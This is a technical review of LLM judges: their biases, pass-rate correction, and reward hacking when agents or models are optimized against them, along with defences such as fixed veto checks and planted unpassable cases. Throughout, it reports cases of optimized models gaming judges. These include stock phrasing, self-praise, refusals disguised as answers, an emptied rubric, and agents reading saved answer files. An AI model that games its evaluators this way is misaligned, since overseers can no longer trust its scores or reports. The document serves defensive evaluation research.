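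Judges can also favour their own writing, or AI writing in general. On Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o chose the human text over the AI text only 7.5% of the time. The newer o3 chose the human text 67.7% of the time, but o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which also reason before answering, did so only 25.8% and 31.5% of the time. These figures don't separate a preference for a model's own text from a preference for any AI text. Researchers at Meta have found that judges still prefer AI-written sections of research papers.

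Leniency, which added 1.85 points to the average patent draft's score, is common but not universal. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o accepted almost no faulty code on two benchmarks when it had to explain its verdict, but it rejected more of the correct code. The judge of merge conflicts was also strict. It accepted only 64.6% of the solutions that people found acceptable, and none that they found unacceptable. Whether a judge is too lenient or too strict seems to depend on the task and the prompt, and there is no clear sign that newer models are better calibrated.

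Finally, a judge may grade the same work differently when asked again. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues had two LLM judges each grade the same 52 papers four times. GPT-6 Astra gave a paper the same overall grade every time in 86.5% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 57.7%, so even very recent models can be inconsistent. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on individual criteria, giving the same answer all four times on more than 92% of them. But a paper had to meet every criterion to pass, so one changed answer could change its overall grade.

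Consistency alone doesn't prove that a judge is good, because a judge can make the same mistakes every time, as Qwen 3 8B did. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, it had the strongest preference for one position and was also the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

### Correcting a pass rate

Developers who know how often a judge errs can correct the pass rate it reports. Suppose people check a sample and find that the judge passes 90% of good work and 30% of bad work. If t is the true share of good work, the judge will pass a share

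p = 0.9t + 0.3(1 − t).

Solving for t gives

t = (p − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3).

If a judge passes 90% of good work and 30% of bad work, and it passes 60% of an agent's work overall, the share of that agent's work that is actually good is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 50%. With 50 good pieces and 50 bad ones, for example, the judge passes 45 of the good and 15 of the bad, or 60 in total.

The correction needs good estimates of both error rates. Shahidi and colleagues' original judge passed 89% of working changes and about half of faulty ones, but the rate for faulty changes comes from only 13 faults and has a standard error of about 14 points. The judge passed about 83% of all changes, and moving the rate for faulty changes up or down by one standard error gives a corrected pass rate between 76% and 89%.

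The formula also assumes that the error rates are stable, but they may change when the agent does. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested this with 35 agents' attempts at 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified. On the same problem, the judges were 21 to 26 percentage points more likely to accept a failed fix from the stronger half of the agents than from the weaker half. All the judges showed this pattern, including GPT-6 Sol. Stronger agents probably make mistakes that are harder to spot.

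Suppose an optimizer changes the agent in the first example, and the judge's pass rate rises from 60% to 66%. With the old error rates, the formula puts the share of good work at (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 60%, an apparent gain of ten points. But if the judge now passes 42% of bad work instead of 30%, the true share of good work is (0.66 − 0.42) / (0.9 − 0.42) = 50%, the same as before. Developers need people to check a fresh sample of the new version's work to tell these two cases apart.

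## What happens when an agent is optimized against an LLM judge?

A judge's error rates can change when an agent becomes stronger. They can change much more when the agent is optimized against the judge, because the optimizer keeps whatever the judge passes, including outputs it passes by mistake.

The judge in the earlier example passes 90% of good work and 30% of bad work, so it passes 60% of an agent's work when half of it is good. An optimizer tries hundreds of edits to the agent's prompt. Some make bad work look better without making any of it good, which raises the share of bad work that passes to 60%. The judge now passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75% of the agent's work. The score has risen by 15 points, but the share of good work is still 50%.

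### Why the errors do not average out

Suppose an LLM judge gives short stories slightly higher scores when they end on a solemn line. An agent that always writes such endings gains a little on every story. Testing it on 1,000 briefs instead of 50 doesn't remove the judge's bias, and it makes the optimizer more likely to keep the solemn endings.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

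J = r + B + ε,

where r is the true quality of the work, B is the effect of the judge's biases and ε is random noise. Averaging over many tasks removes ε but leaves B. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of B while the average of r stays flat or falls. As in the GRPO example, the harmful biases are those that favour one kind of work over another.

How much an optimizer gains from fooling the judge depends on how good the agent already is. If t is the share of good work, and the judge passes a share g of good work and f of bad work, the score is

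p = gt + f(1 − t).

Raising t by one point raises the score by g − f points, and raising f by one point raises it by 1 − t points. In the example above, these gains start at 0.6 and 0.5, so real improvement raises the score slightly more. For an agent whose work is good only 20% of the time, they are 0.6 and 0.8, so fooling the judge raises it more. Once f has reached 60%, each point of real improvement adds only 0.3 points to the score, so early hacking also weakens the incentive to improve later.

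The method of optimization also affects how often an agent exploits the judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training a model's weights, choosing among finished attempts and editing a prompt. Suppose an agent produces a flourish that the judge likes once in 1,000 attempts. Sampling 16 attempts per task and keeping the best will select the flourish on only 1.6% of tasks. Reinforcement learning makes the flourish more likely each time it is rewarded, until it may appear in nearly every answer. Adding one line to a prompt can have the same effect immediately, but a person can read that line and delete it.

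The best-known early evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who studied reward models in 2023, before developers commonly used LLM judges as rewards. They optimized against one reward model, the proxy, and measured the results with another, the "gold" model, which stood in for true quality. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), optimizing beyond a certain point lowered the gold score. Researchers call this overoptimization. They usually describe the proxy score as continuing to rise while true quality peaks and then falls, but Wahi notes that true quality can also rise throughout or fall from the start, depending on which of the proxy's errors the optimizer can reach.

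### A field report

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt optimization in commercial use, for agents that reviewed contracts, checked compliance with legal policies and assessed code.

In one case, an LLM judge compared an agent's explanation of a faulty contract clause with a human reviewer's explanation. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. Although nobody had pointed the optimizer to this preference, it changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a stock passage containing those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change.

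A wrong label caused a worse failure. A program that imported the reviewers' decisions labeled a clause compliant whenever the record lacked an expected phrase, even if the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. One contract was labeled compliant even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt. A more capable judge that followed the same label would have made the same mistake.

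The optimizer could also exploit faults in ordinary code. In an early prototype, it was rewriting a judge's prompt to bring the judge's 1-to-5 marks for code closer to reference marks. One edit replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving marks in the expected format, and the evaluation program filled in a 3 each time. A constant 3 was closer to the reference marks than the judge's many 4s and 5s, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimizer kept the empty rubric. Agents in other early runs found the expected answers in saved files, much as coding agents have found published solutions.

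Wahi also tried to repair the judge of code quality, which was too generous to tidy-looking code. It gave one program 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. A human expert gave it 1. The table shows six rounds of repair on 54 code directories:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement with the reference | Mean error |
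|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 46.3% (25 of 54) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each mark | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum marks for code with one kind of memory fault | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Steps for checking the reasoning | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum marks for code with a second kind of memory fault | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the mark, with the same rubric | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

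The only change that clearly helped was asking the judge for reasons before the mark, and it brought agreement on just three more directories than the original prompt. Engineers had supplied only 15 of the reference marks, and a model tuned to come within 0.3 of the engineers' marks had supplied the other 39. The judge's prompt was developed on a subset of 15 directories and matched 80% of the marks there. If those were the 15 that the engineers marked, the judge matched 12 of the engineers' marks but only 16 of the model's 39, or 41%. The gap could mean that Wahi had fitted the prompt too closely to the subset, or that the model's marks were wrong.

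Zhang and colleagues, who used smaller judges and different tasks, found the opposite order more accurate in most of their settings, so developers should test both orders on the judge they are using.

Field reports cannot show how often such failures happen, because engineers write about the ones they notice. The test sets were also small (9 to 100 cases), and the pass rates come from single runs. But the rise from 23.1% to 80.0% is too large to be noise, and because precision did not change, it is a clear case of hacking.

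### How completely can training fool a judge?

Mathematics problems have known correct answers, so researchers can count how often a judge passes a wrong answer during training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic. The reward came from a judge's estimate of whether the answer was correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, which Wang used only to measure the results.

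The 0.5-billion-parameter model started with 33% accuracy. The table shows what happened under seven different judges:

| Judge | Accuracy after 150 steps | Test answers the judge accepted, before and after | Wrong answers accepted in training, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
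| OLMo-2-7B | 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11% | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |

(For the last column, Wang set each judge's passing mark so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training. The later figures cover steps 101 to 150.)

The first row closely resembles the worked example, with more false passes and no change in accuracy. Under the two weakest judges, the model nearly lost the ability to solve the problems, while those judges accepted every test answer.

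Some of these wrong answers looked like ordinary solutions. In one that Qwen2.5-7B accepted, the 1.5-billion-parameter model worked through a problem about pictures correctly until the final line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Some researchers have suggested that the speed of hacking depends on how much more capable the judge is than the model it trains. Wang tested this with pairs of models and judges chosen in advance. The 0.5-billion-parameter model fooled its 3-billion-parameter judge about 3.5 times sooner than the larger model fooled its 7-billion-parameter judge. The first pair had the wider gap in ability, so if the suggestion were right, it should have taken at least as long. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was a better predictor of how completely training would fool it, with a correlation of −0.69 over 12 combinations of model and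 judge. Size was only a rough guide to that ability. Twelve combinations are too few to rule out an effect of the gap.

When Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward, the larger model gained 5.4 percentage points. The smaller one gained 2.2, which could be due to chance, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is not evidence against that judge. However, its collapse under the weaker judges is evidence against them.

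### Which weaknesses does training find?

A judge can have many weaknesses, and training may never exploit some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 types of worthless answer to mathematics problems, such as meaningless text, that some judges accept even when they can see the correct answer. They predicted which type training would exploit first from its exposure:

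exposure = (how often the model produces it) × (how often the judge accepts it) × (answers per training step).

With 256 answers per step, a type of answer that the model produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 6.1 rewards per step. A type that the model produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The model should therefore learn the first type sooner, although the judge is worse at detecting the second.

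The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against seven judges in 36 main runs, and hacking took hold in 12. In all 12, the first type of hack to take hold had the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it also the type the judge accepted most often. The researchers then ran six more experiments in which only two types competed, and exposure correctly predicted the winner every time. Auditing the judge alone would have missed four of these six winners.

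All the hacking occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO's formula helps explain why. An answer has an advantage of about 2.65 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only 0.58 if the judge accepts six. When a worthless answer to a hard problem passes, it is often the only one accepted, so training strengthens it more. Developers tend to use reinforcement learning on tasks their agent does badly, where a false pass has the greatest effect.

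A judge's accuracy on the model's normal answers was a poor predictor of whether the model would learn to fool it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on these answers and another 93.3%, but on hard problems the model learned to fool the first in all three runs and the second in one. The first judge was worse at rejecting worthless answers, which were too rare before training to affect its accuracy much.

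The main limitation is that the researchers had to plant the worthless answers in the model's earlier training. Before they did, only 19 of 174,760 responses were of these types, and none became common in the runs without planting. Fluent wrong answers are a more immediate problem because, as Wang's results show, models already write many of them.

Wang and colleagues planted weaknesses in the judge instead. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on medical questions or on following instructions, with rubric scores as rewards. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The researchers kept the two scores separate, so they could see when training began to favour the bonus over the rubric.

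The model learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It usually started earlier when the favored feature was already associated with good answers. The researchers measured this association with an odds ratio, the odds that a successful answer had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. On the instruction-following task, the chosen words had a ratio of 1.09 and the model began exploiting them at step 116, while self-praise had a ratio of 0.53 and exploitation began at step 478. A model that is learning to write good answers apparently picks up features that come with them and then exaggerates those features. This is a problem for judging fiction, where a vivid image may well be a sign of good writing until every sentence has one. But six settings is a small sample, and in the other two the model did not exploit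 the bias before training ended.

The damage was large in some cases. After training on medical questions, the model scored 47.4 on HealthBench with the ordinary rubric reward and 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise, compared with 42.8 before training. The models trained to follow instructions show why a second LLM judge may not expose the problem:

| Reward | Instruction-following test | Arena-Hard |
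|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Rubric only | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Rubric and bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The Arena-Hard benchmark uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers with another model's. The model that had learned to praise itself scored higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained without the bonus, although it was much worse at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge also gave higher scores to self-praise.

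### Errors in applying a rubric and errors in the rubric

A planted bonus makes hacking easy to measure, but it doesn't show how serious a judge's natural errors are. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with two unmodified judges, the weaker GPT-4o mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used as a training judge, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the judges' verdicts against the same rubrics.

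Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three checking models rejected it. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so most of the apparent improvement late in training was false. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

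On HealthBench, which measures the damage separately, the score of the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the end and reached 0.316. Training on the weaker judge's rewards helped at first, so Gunjal and colleagues' gains with it may be real. The judge's own score did not show the later decline, because it peaked at or near the last measurement in every run.

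The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the answer covered only some of them. For example, a judge might give full credit for naming a drug when the criterion also requires the dose. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29.4% it accepted a related statement in place of the one required. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria should help with the first group but would do little for the other two.

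A better judge also cannot correct a rubric that leaves out something important. Even after training with GPT-OSS-120B, strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the original model when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria rewarded including specific information, so adding claims was a good way to raise the score. The link between these criteria and the longer, weaker answers is a correlation, and judges without a rubric have their own biases. Still, a maintainer would recognize the problem, since a code change can meet every listed requirement and also contain a lot that nobody asked for.

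### Do reasoning judges and panels prevent hacking?

Judges that reason before they answer do better on many tests of judging. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes them safer to train with. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality, as Gao and colleagues had done with their gold reward model, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others first reasoned as GPT-OSS-120B did. The researchers then used the judges to train three models on about 117,000 general requests.

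Training against the non-reasoning judges led to severe reward hacking every time. The models received almost perfect scores from the judge they were trained against, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the fall. Rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B brought the judges' scores closer to its own, but neither the rubrics nor a penalty for moving far from the starting model prevented the hacking.

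With the reasoning judges, the scores from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising. But the highest-scoring model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround each refusal with text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as correct. The researchers inspected 100 of its outputs, and all of them used this strategy.

The deception also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred this model's output to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. The much more capable Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. A version trained on pairwise comparisons scored 90.8%, so comparing answers instead of grading them separately did not solve the problem. Changing GPT-OSS-120B's instructions to target the deception did not stop it either.

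A developer looking only at the scores would have seen improvement on the training judge, the supposed gold standard and a public benchmark. Reading a single output would have revealed that it contained no story. The effect was weaker on Arena-Hard when training started from the other two models. The judges that failed date from 2025, so newer judges may be harder to deceive. The deception emerged late, and a shorter test could have missed it, because scores rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then rapidly.

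The reasoning judges probably shared some of GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses because they had learned to reason from its examples. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without those examples, the models optimized against these judges got undeservedly high scores from them but not from GPT-OSS-120B. A gold judge is therefore a less independent check when the training judge has learned from it.

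Another possible defence is to combine the votes of several judges. If five judges each wrongly reject 30% of good answers and their errors are independent, a majority vote rejects only about 16% of them. If the judges all reject the same good answers, the majority vote still rejects 30%.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show how shared errors reach the trained model. In 814 runs, they trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. With lenient judges, the models learned to answer everything, so they made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted an answer only if it gave it a probability of correctness above 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it had given 0.96.

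Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 12 of the 750 training questions that were about capitals of former states, and this judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had been able to name before, although none of them had appeared in training. It still named almost all the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers prevented it from writing "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so training had not erased this information.

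To check the cause, the researchers copied a judge's verdicts and changed only the 12 on capitals of former states. In a less strict version of the experiment, accepting all 12 answers led Llama to refuse 5% of the questions about such capitals that it had known how to answer, while rejecting all 12 led it to refuse 90%. Llama had generalized from a few consistent mistakes, but isolated mistakes mostly affected only the questions on which they occurred. On training questions, judges rewarded their own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

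A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 answers. The two models trained on its verdicts refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they could name before training. Although the judges came from different laboratories, they often rejected the same correct answers. In a comparison of four of them, when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

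The loss did not show up in the models' overall accuracy or in the number of questions they declined, because they declined more questions of some kinds and fewer of others. The strictest setting exaggerates the problem. When judges accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama still lost about 40% of the former-state capitals with two of the four judges, but only 3% and 7% with the other two.

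These were short factual questions, but one result applies more directly to writing. In all eight runs that tested it, optimizing against a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers on new questions. The form of an answer, unlike a particular fact, carries over easily to new tasks. If all the judges on a panel reward ornate prose, adding more judges that do the same will not keep an agent from learning to write it.

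### Does this explain the fiction that models rate highly?

In an analysis of GPT-5's fiction published in August 2025, Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich found that the model's literary style often made little sense. He argued that OpenAI had optimized GPT-5 to write text that other language models would rate highly, even if people found it incoherent.

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes Heilig's later tests of models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. Other versions added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, until the text was almost meaningless. One ended with "Photons whispering prayers". Heilig repeatedly asked the models to rate the literary quality of such texts out of 10,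 and they consistently gave nonsense higher ratings, even with reasoning switched on.

Independent evidence supports part of this finding. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether leading models could identify creative expressions and expressions that don't make sense in context. The models did much better than chance overall but had particular trouble identifying the expressions that don't make sense. The researchers had also found one of these in GPT-5's own writing, the whisper that embarrassed the chairs. A model that writes such phrases and doesn't notice them in other texts would be a poor judge of its own fiction.

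Heilig's tests are good evidence of a bias in how these models judge prose, but they don't show that training against an LLM judge caused GPT-5's style. Heilig tested finished models, and a model could have learned from its pretraining text both to write dense imagery and to rate it highly. The article also reports no human ratings of the same sentences. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, was not sure that human readers would be so different.

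A direct test would train copies of one starting model with different rewards and ask readers to compare the resulting stories. Jia and colleagues came closest to this with their base model, whose WritingBench score rose while many of its responses became unreadable. This is evidence that training can cause faults in writing, but the model was different and the fault was cruder than GPT-5's.

After the first analysis appeared, Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment", and suspected that OpenAI had modified the model to recognize them. If so, lower ratings for those phrases in a repeat of the original test would not show that the model had become a better judge of other prose.

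## How can fixed checks and judgements be combined, and real progress confirmed?

Teaching a judge to recognize one set of nonsense phrases fixes only that weakness, and an optimizer can still find others. A more general remedy is to limit the effect of the judge's verdict, or to tie the verdict to something the agent cannot influence, such as a coded check, a body of expert work, a set of examples with known faults, or a fact that a program recorded in advance.

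### Fixed checks with a veto

After the failures in commercial use, Wahi rebuilt the optimizer so that no language model could adopt its own proposal. One model diagnoses the agent's failures, a second drafts an edit to the agent's prompt, and a third, the auditor, reviews the draft. Only a coordinating agent can run tests or change the prompt, and it must follow a fixed rule.

Let S be the current prompt and S ⊕ p the prompt after an edit p. M(p) is 1 if the edit passes every fixed check, T(p) is 1 if the auditor approves it, and R is the share of training cases that the agent passes. The coordinator applies the edit only if

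M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

and keeps it only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

The auditor can block an edit that passed the fixed checks, but it cannot approve one that failed them. The checks limit how many examples and instructions an edit may change. They also search the new text for instructions to open files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still has a valid structure and specifies the same output format. All this takes very little compute compared with testing the agent. In one run on 100 cases, the three models used about 15,000 tokens to produce and review an edit, while the tests used about 45 million.

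Over roughly 50 rounds of optimization on ten sets of cases, Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The agent passed a case that no honest agent could pass | 1 |

The auditor approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading an edit is evidently not enough to tell how the agent will behave with it, so rerunning the agent is the more important safeguard.

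The total of 13 is somewhat high. The instructions for the model that drafted the edits allowed three new examples per round, while the fixed check allowed one, so the two rejections for too many examples may reflect a mismatch between two files. The total also includes the early placeholder incident, but by Wahi's own account the program accepted that edit and only a human audit caught it. Excluding these three leaves ten clear cases.

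The coordinator also sets aside some cases at the start and never shows them to the other models. On the largest set, optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalization. But the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged test could move the result by one. Most of the other sets were too small for a useful held-out group.

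The idea of an unpassable case came from a mistake in a set of 47 contract cases. One case required the agent to flag the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no sensible reading of the contract would support. Agents that had found the saved answers passed all 47 cases. Without access to the answer files, the same agent passed 68.1%. Wahi now recommends planting an unpassable case in every set and auditing any perfect score. This can expose leaked answers however the agent found them, unless the agent fails the planted case on purpose.

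Developers can also look for cheating in the record of an agent's actions, but models do not yet do this reliably. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, asked models to find the commands with which research agents had cheated. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found about 73% of these commands on average, and about 70% of its flags were correct.

The edit that made the agent open every explanation with the judge's preferred terms raised R, contained no forbidden instruction and kept the output format. Wahi's rule would keep such an edit unless the auditor rejected it, which is a serious gap. Wahi lists judges that require particular wording among the problems with no fixed remedy. The drafting model could also get a rejected edit past the auditor, because it can revise the edit up to three times and has access to the auditor's earlier objections.

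### Tests and a judge in coding

In software work, tests are a natural choice for the veto, and a judge can assess what they don't cover. In experiments by Shum and colleagues, coding agents trained with both tests and a judge did better than agents trained with either alone.

Li, Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, combined tests and a judge at an earlier stage, when choosing training data. They wanted coding agents to work better with users who clarify their requests or change their minds, so they had language models play such users in conversations about tasks that already had tests. They kept a conversation only if a weaker model scored at most 40% on the tests and a stronger one at least 70%. An LLM judge also had to find it realistic and confirm that it did not give away the solution.

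For comparison, the researchers built a second training set without running the tests, using a judge to compare the models' solutions with the correct ones:

| Training data for Qwen3.5-4B | Programming problems | The same, spread over a conversation | Work on real projects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 36.8 | 23.0 | 3.2 | 21.0 |
| Chosen with tests and a judge | 42.8 | 43.2 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
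| Chosen with a judge only | 28.0 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 25.0 |

Without the tests, most of the gain disappeared, and the agent became worse than the untrained model at ordinary programming problems. The judge accepted too much unsuitable data even though it was given the correct solutions. The experiment did not include a version with tests alone, so it does not show how much the judge adds to the tests.

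Neither project shows how much a maintainer would value the judge's contribution, because tests supplied most of the final scores.

### Rubrics learned from expert work

Fiction and academic prose have no test suite that can reject a bad draft, but there are many good examples of both. Li, Jin and colleagues first checked whether judges could recognize them. They removed a section from a published paper, such as the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol served as both writers and judges, and the judges saw each pair of sections in both orders. They chose the AI-written section over the expert original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing of writer and judge.

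Ordinary rubrics made the evaluation worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote the instructions for creating each paper's rubric, the AI version scored higher than the original every time. These rubrics listed the claims, methods and results a section should mention, so an AI-written introduction that summarized the entire paper scored well, while the original lost marks for details its author had sensibly left out.

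The researchers therefore optimized the instruction from which a model writes the rubrics. They scored each version of the instruction by the gap

G = (average score of the expert texts) − (average score of the model's texts).

A second model received the gap and the examples where the AI text was rated above the human text, then revised the instruction to widen the gap. The revisions had to be based on real quality rather than superficial signs of human authorship. The process used only 13 papers, eight for optimization and five for checking. On the five checking papers, the gap rose from −4.2 to a peak of +2.76. The new rubrics reward a section for staying within its role in the paper and for well-chosen details.

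The next step was to train Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO, using scores from these rubrics as rewards. The researchers call the method RL-XAR, for reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. Training eventually exhausts a rubric, so they then looked for new rubrics on which the improved model still fell short of the experts. They trained on two rounds of rubrics and kept a third for evaluation. On the scale below, the expert originals score 10:

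| Model | Round 1 rubrics | Round 2 rubrics | Round 3 rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Trained on round 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, for comparison | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

After the first round of training, the model outscored the experts on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score fell sharply on the round 2 rubrics. Some of this drop was expected because the researchers had designed those rubrics to find this model's faults. Still, the faults were real, and the round 1 score had not revealed them. On the round 3 rubrics, which were not used in training, the final model gained 1.2 points and tied with Claude Opus 5.5.

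The human evidence is favourable but limited. In a blind comparison on sections of their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times and the untrained one twice. For stories that broke off in the middle of a scene, they preferred the trained model 19 times to 1. If the models were equally good, a split as uneven as 16 to 2 would occur less than once in 500 tries, so luck is not the main concern. However, the researchers had invented the method, and they did not compare the trained model with a copy trained on ordinary rubrics, which would have been a fairer test. The results therefore support training on rubrics but give little evidence on whether rubrics learned from experts are better than others.

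The method also did poorly on Wikipedia articles, where the rubric score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6. The researchers partly blame the judge that applied the rubrics during training. Even with the learned rubrics, a weaker judge, Qwen3.5-27B, still scored AI text above human text for stories and Wikipedia articles.

A rubric trained to separate experts from models might only learn to recognize human writing. Li, Jin and colleagues tested this by dividing human-written papers into three levels of quality and comparing each group with GPT-5.6. The human lead was 1.39 points for the best papers, 0.95 for the middle group and 0.37 for the weakest. If the rubrics only detected human writing, the lead should have been about the same for all three groups, so they must respond to quality, though they might also respond to human authorship.

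Judges can also overlook changes that a few lines of code would catch. The experts' story passages averaged 17 words per sentence and the untrained model's 13, but RL-XAR raised the model's average to 27. The researchers then multiplied the judge's reward by a coded score for how closely sentence length, punctuation and similar features matched the expert's passage. The average fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. Matching such statistics doesn't make a story good, as the weak metrics for fiction showed, but it can stop a model from drifting into a strange style that its judge misses.

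### Evaluators that change with the agent

RL-XAR renews its rubrics between rounds of training. Other methods update the evaluator more often, on the grounds that an agent's faults change as it learns and old criticism stops being useful. This creates a new risk that scores will rise without the work improving. For example, an agent may learn to end every story on a solemn line while its evaluator learns to favour solemn lines. Preventing this requires a check that is independent of both.

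Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, use an external score for this purpose. Their method, ECHO, trains an agent together with a critic, a model that writes criticism. The agent attempts a task, such as buying a product that meets a list of requirements on a simulated shopping site, and the environment returns a score s₀ between 0 and 1. The critic writes eight different criticisms, and the agent tries again with each. If a new attempt scores s, the critic's reward is

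g = ln((1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s + 0.1)).

The formula gives more credit for improving work that is already good. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns the critic 0.29, and raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05. GRPO then updates both models. Average scores over four environments show how much the updates to the critic matter:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 70.6 | 74.1 |
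| With a critic that never changes | 69.5 | 73.0 |
| With a critic that learns alongside the agent | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Using a fixed critic gave slightly worse results than using none. The critic in ECHO is rewarded only when the environment's score rises, so it gains nothing by merely agreeing with the agent. But the critic and the agent both depend on that one score, which a task like writing a short story doesn't provide. Li, Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that if the score is biased, both models will learn the bias.

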